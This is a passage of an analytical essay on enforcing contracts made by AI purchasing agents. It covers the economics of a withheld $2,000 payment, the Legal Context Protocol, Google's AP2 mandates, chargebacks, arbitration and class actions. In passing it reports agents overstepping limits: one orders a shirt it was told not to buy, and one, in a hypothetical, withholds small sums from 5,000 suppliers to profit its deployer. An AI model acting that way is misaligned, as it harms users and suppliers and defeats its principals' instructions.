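Let *p* be the chance that withholding the money leads to a successful claim, and *L* the total the printer must then pay, including the $2,000 itself. Withholding stops being profitable when

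*p* × *L* > $2,000

If one breach in five leads to a successful claim, *L* must exceed $2,000 ÷ 0.2 = $10,000 for the breach to be unprofitable. A court would award only $2,160, including a year's interest at 8%, so the printer would pay $432 per breach on average and gain $1,568.

In 1998 the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell proposed that courts close gaps of this kind by dividing the harm by the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay for it, which would give $10,000 here. Courts mostly refuse to do this in contract cases. American courts rarely award punitive damages for breach of contract. Neither American nor English courts enforce penalties, so they would probably not enforce a clause that turned a $2,000 debt into a $10,000 one. This makes some sense, because a printer that honestly but wrongly believed the paper was damp would owe the $10,000 too.

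The alternative is to raise *p*, the share of unpaid mills that claim multiplied by the share of claims that succeed. The invented percentages below show which share matters more.

| Situation | Mills that claim | Claims that succeed | *p* | *L* must exceed | Printer's average gain if *L* is $2,160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25% | 80% | 20% | $10,000 | $1,568 |
| Better records | 25% | 96% | 24% | $8,333 | $1,482 |
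| Cheaper claims | 90% | 80% | 72% | $2,778 | $445 |
| Both | 90% | 96% | 86% | $2,315 | $134 |

Better records alone help little because most unpaid mills never pursue a claim far enough to need evidence. They help more if they also make claims cheaper to bring, or if printers pay without a hearing once they see the evidence.

Loss of reputation could provide the remaining deterrent. Suppose the printer buys $200,000 of paper a year, and mills that hear about the unpaid bill withdraw a 2% discount. That would cost the printer $4,000 a year, so even at the starting point, a 40% chance of other mills finding out would be just enough to make withholding payment unprofitable. But this works only if the mills blame the printer and not just its AI agent, which the printer can replace.

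### Finding the firm behind the agent

The mill knows who its debtor is because it delivered paper to the printer's address and received nine payments from the printer's bank account. A company that sells data or computing time to an AI agent may have no delivery address to help it identify its debtor.

Fisher and McCormack (2026) argue in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* that the payment is then the best clue to the buyer's identity. David Fisher runs Integra Ledger, a blockchain company, and Bridget McCormack heads the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers arbitrations. Banks have to check who their customers are, so an ordinary payment can be traced to a person or company. A payment from a cryptocurrency wallet shows only that someone with a certain digital key approved it. Fisher and McCormack conclude that a seller paid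 this way has no recourse, which is slightly too strong. Many people buy their cryptocurrency on an exchange that checks identities, and a court can order the exchange to reveal a customer's name, though few sellers would go to that trouble over $2,000.

They also describe a technical standard called ERC-8004, which gives an AI agent a portable identifier and a public track record on the Ethereum blockchain. They acknowledge that a good track record doesn't reveal who is behind the agent. A company name on an order also doesn't prove that the company sent it. Fisher and McCormack cite an FBI figure of more than $2.9 billion in reported US losses in 2023 from business email compromise, a fraud that typically involves posing as a company's executive or supplier.

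### Proving what the agents agreed

The mill must next prove that the printer owed $2,000 for the tenth delivery. Two AI agents usually leave a long record of their messages, but each firm keeps its own copy, and the copies may differ.

In April 2026 McCormack and the law professor David Hoffman published *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*. According to the American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they argue that courts will decide these disputes using doctrines not designed for autonomous agents, with costly and unpredictable results. They don't expect the market to fix this by itself.

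In the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, McCormack recounts the paper's opening example. Because of a configuration error, a manufacturer's purchasing agent accepts terms that require the manufacturer to cover third-party claims against its suppliers, even where the supplier was at fault. Over a weekend, the agent completes 12,000 transactions. On Monday, the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. By the time anyone notices, the manufacturer has ratified most of the deals.

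The example illustrates a problem of evidence better than one of ratification. The manufacturer now has to find out which of its 12,000 contracts contain the clause and what each version says. Ratification is probably not its main problem. If the AI agent is the manufacturer's tool, the contracts bound the manufacturer on Saturday without ratification. If agency law applied instead, the manufacturer could hardly have ratified terms that no human there had read.

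### The Legal Context Protocol

To supply that evidence, the AAA and Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol (LCP), a free, open standard, on 24 June 2026. Under the core rule in a pre-launch draft (Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*), a seller only has to put a small file at a fixed address on its website, with a link to a downloadable copy of its terms.

The rest is optional. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes how the fuller version works:

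1. Before it commits, the buyer's agent downloads the terms for the transaction and calculates their hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the document.
2. The agent compares this with the fingerprint that the seller quoted.
3. If they match and the agent accepts the terms, the payment record stores the fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms.
4. In a dispute, either side can recalculate the fingerprint from its own copy and compare it with the stored one.

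The protocol has four levels, and Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* matches each to a legal question.

| Level | What it adds | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terms at a known address | The buyer could have found them |
| 2 | A fingerprint of the terms | Which version applied |
| 3 | The buyer's digital signature on that fingerprint | The buyer accepted that version |
| 4 | A method for resolving disputes, a jurisdiction and contact details | Where a claim goes |

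The appendix is too optimistic about level 1. It describes US courts as generally holding buyers to terms that are conspicuous enough, even if the buyer never clicked to accept them. But in *Nguyen v Barnes & Noble* (2014), a US appeals court refused to hold a customer to an arbitration clause behind a link at the bottom of each page. A program that always looks for terms in the same place has fairer notice than a person who overlooked a link, so a court might treat it differently.

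At level 2, the protocol attaches the fingerprint to a payment, but the mill is suing over a payment that never came. The nine earlier payments may solve this problem. If each carried the fingerprint of the contract for ten deliveries, the printer's payments would prove the terms on which it owed the tenth payment. A seller whose buyer never paid anything would need the signature from level 3. In both cases the fingerprint must cover the deal the agents negotiated, because a fingerprint of the mill's standard terms would not prove the price.

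The American Arbitration Association (AAA) states that LCP "does not make an agreement enforceable". LCP also doesn't prove that the paper arrived dry or that the printer's agent stayed within its instructions. McCormack presents the AAA as neutral because it has no commercial stake in the number of transactions. That is a fair point, but the AAA charges for arbitrations and would gain if sellers named it as their forum.

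It is unclear how many sellers use the protocol. The press release in Cejvan (2026), *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*, names 17 founding contributors, including Google, IBM, the retailer Wayfair and the stablecoin company Circle. Many of the others are blockchain or digital identity companies. OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard are not on the list. The release does not give the number of websites that publish their terms this way, and a company can contribute to a standard without using it.

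### What a signed payment mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with a different question, whether the user authorised the agent to buy something. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The steps, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies, are roughly these:

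1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants. The user approves this on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary deterministic code and not on a language model.
2. This creates two signed "open" mandates. The Checkout Mandate sets limits on what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate sets limits on how it may pay. Both name the agent's digital key.
3. When the price drops, the shop signs a checkout listing the shoes and their price.
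4. The agent signs "closed" versions of both mandates, tied to that checkout by its hash.
5. The shop checks the purchase against the user's limits. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment, then releases a payment credential.
6. The shop and its payment processor issue receipts.

If the user is present, they approve the actual purchase, so the open mandates are unnecessary. In a dispute, someone recalculates the hashes to check that all the documents match. The mandates can then serve "as evidence as to what the user, and each role saw". AP2 leaves others to decide how long to keep the mandates, how to retrieve them and how a bank or court should interpret them.

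The mandate is useful evidence. If the shop received a mandate for shoes under $100 and sold the agent a pair for $90, the user can hardly deny having authorised the purchase. If the shop charged $150, its own checks should have stopped the sale. AP2 also eases the old problem of agents with secret limits, because the seller sees the relevant limits before completing the sale. The user's overall budget can stay in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies, so the shop need not learn how much more it could have charged.

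The rule against using one approval for several purchases looks weak. It forbids the shopping agent to present the open mandates again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but the specification elsewhere treats that agent as a potential attacker. The company holding the card details sees each payment and should enforce the rule as well.

### Purchases within the limits that the user did not want

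Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an AI agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task.

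AP2 should prevent this mistake, if everyone involved insists on it, because the user never signed a mandate to buy a shirt. The agent in the example was able to order only because the retailer accepted a general permission the user had given earlier. A Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, though it would not expressly require those records to be linked across companies. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill in July, and it will lapse unless this Congress passes it before the next one begins in January.

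In Wagman's harder example, a user asks for a family holiday for up to $5,000, and the agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within the budget, and every company supplies what the agent ordered. The mandates prove that the user authorised the spending, but not that this was the holiday the user had in mind. If the user had signed a limit on the dates, the airline's system would have rejected the booking. The user could also have signed a limit on the distance to the beach, but nobody lists everything they care about.

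*ADRP* (2026), a draft that an individual submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, separates these two kinds of dispute. It has no official standing. Code would settle whether the signatures and limits match. Whether the purchase met the user's intent would depend on criteria the parties had written down in advance, or on arbitration if those criteria were missing or too vague. The division is sensible, but most of the hard cases will end up in arbitration, because a user who could have written precise criteria would probably have got the right holiday and had no dispute.

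Contract law usually makes the user, not the airline, bear this loss, but what the agent's provider owes the user is unsettled. Wagman, who thinks no rule decides who bears the loss, suggests putting it on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, and points out that card networks have done something similar. When they introduced chip cards, they made the party that had not adopted the chip bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. They could likewise put the loss on a shop that accepts an agent's order without a mandate, or on a provider that lets its agent buy without one.

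### Chargebacks and payments that nobody can reverse

A chargeback lets a buyer's bank take a card payment back from the seller, so it does not help the mill, which was never paid. If the printer had paid for the tenth delivery by card, it could have disputed the charge, and the mill might have lost the $2,000 until it proved its case.

Shops face the same risk from consumers' AI agents. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, warns of more chargebacks where a shop can't prove that the user authorised the purchase. Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026) reports that merchants are expected to bear the risk of fraud for now, as they do in most online sales.

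The law on unauthorised payments gives users limited protection against their own agents. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised. The rules for debit cards and bank transfers are similar. A consumer who gives another person the means to pay is normally liable for what that person spends, even if it exceeds the consumer's instructions, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting the payments. These rules were written with people in mind, but it would be strange if lending a card to a program gave more protection than lending it to a relative. Payments by a thief who hijacks the agent are unauthorised, because the user gave the thief no authority.

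Some card companies may offer more than the law requires. According to the website State of AI, American Express introduced protection for purchases by AI agents in April 2026, but only for agents registered with the company.

Payments in stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, are generally final, so a seller that has been paid need not worry about chargebacks. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) names such payments as one reason that arbitration will matter more. If the printer's agent sent $20,000 instead of $2,000, no bank could reverse the payment, and the printer would have to ask the mill for the difference or sue. The buyer has to bring the claim when a payment is final, while the seller has to if it is reversed, so the payment method can matter more than the contract's terms when the sum is too small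 to sue over.

### A forum that is cheap enough for $2,000

The mill could use a small-claims court. California lets companies claim up to $6,250 there without a lawyer, and the limit in England is generally £10,000. If both firms are in California, the fee is small and the evidence simple, so the mill might well sue. It would be much less likely to sue a printer in another country.

Arbitration works better across borders, because most countries have agreed to enforce foreign awards under the New York Convention of 1958. The mill's terms could name an arbitrator through level 4 of LCP. Human arbitrators are expensive, but the AAA also has an AI Arbitrator, which Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026) describes as limited to two-party construction cases that can be decided on documents alone. Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* reports that the AAA expected to extend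 it in 2026 to other subjects and larger sums. Disputes over unpaid invoices would suit the AI Arbitrator well, since the contract, the delivery scan and the bank statement would settle most of them.

A court or arbitrator deciding the case will have little precedent to follow. No court or arbitral decision from 2025 or 2026 on a contract made by an AI agent appears to have been published, although arbitrations are usually private and some may have dealt with such a contract. Legal Context Protocol notes that there is "no binding authority" on whether an agent that buys from a seller with published terms has accepted them for its principal. The best-known recent ruling, in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, concerned an agent's access to a website. FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* predicts that the first real disputes about purchases will involve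 agents that buy the wrong thing or renew a subscription unexpectedly. The mill's claim is easier than those because the printer kept the paper.

Even if the mill wins, it may not be paid in full. If the printer ignores the judgment, the mill must ask the court for a further order, for instance against the printer's bank account. If the printer is insolvent, the mill will probably get only a fraction of the debt.

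The mill can buy trade credit insurance, which pays most of an invoice when a business customer fails to pay. But the insurer usually delays payment if the customer disputes the debt, so an AI agent that routinely raised a complaint before withholding payment could delay the insurance payout as well.

A payment bond might deter the printer more. After paying the mill, the bond company would want its money back from the printer, and it would be less likely than the mill to give up over $2,000 because it handles many such claims and can refuse to issue another bond. The bond therefore raises *p* in the earlier calculation. It also costs a premium, and it would need clear conditions for payment, or the mill would argue about the damp paper with the bond company instead of the printer.

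### One breach repeated across thousands of contracts

An AI agent that withholds $2,000 from one mill could also withhold $40 from each of 5,000 suppliers, which would gain its deployer $200,000. Each supplier would see what looked like a small accounting error, and almost none would sue for $40.

A class action, in which one claimant sues for everyone in the same position, would make the claim worth bringing. A lawyer who took a third of the $200,000 would earn about $67,000. But the deployer would still profit if one such scheme in five led to a successful class action, since it would pay $40,000 on average and keep $160,000. The chance of the deployer having to pay should be higher than for a single small claim, because the larger sum justifies a proper investigation and one set of logs could prove every breach. Consumer Finance Monitor's list of new kinds of litigation to expect includes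 class actions over errors that AI agents repeat across thousands or millions of transactions.

The contracts may rule out class actions. Many US companies require individual arbitration, and courts have generally enforced such clauses since *AT&T Mobility v Concepcion* (2011). Claimants' lawyers have responded with mass arbitration, filing thousands of individual cases at once. *Promise and Pitfalls of AI In Mass Arbitration* (Schmitz, 2026) examines how AI tools could make these cases more efficient. Mass arbitration works best for consumers and employees, because the company often has to pay most of the fees in each case. A supplier that has to pay its own filing fee gains much less from it.

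AI agents can make class actions harder to bring. The claimants must have enough in common, which is easy to establish when a company has used one standard form. But an agent that negotiates separately with 5,000 suppliers may agree to 5,000 different sets of payment terms, and its deployer could argue that a court must examine each one. A fingerprint of the terms would help by quickly showing which suppliers had identical contracts.
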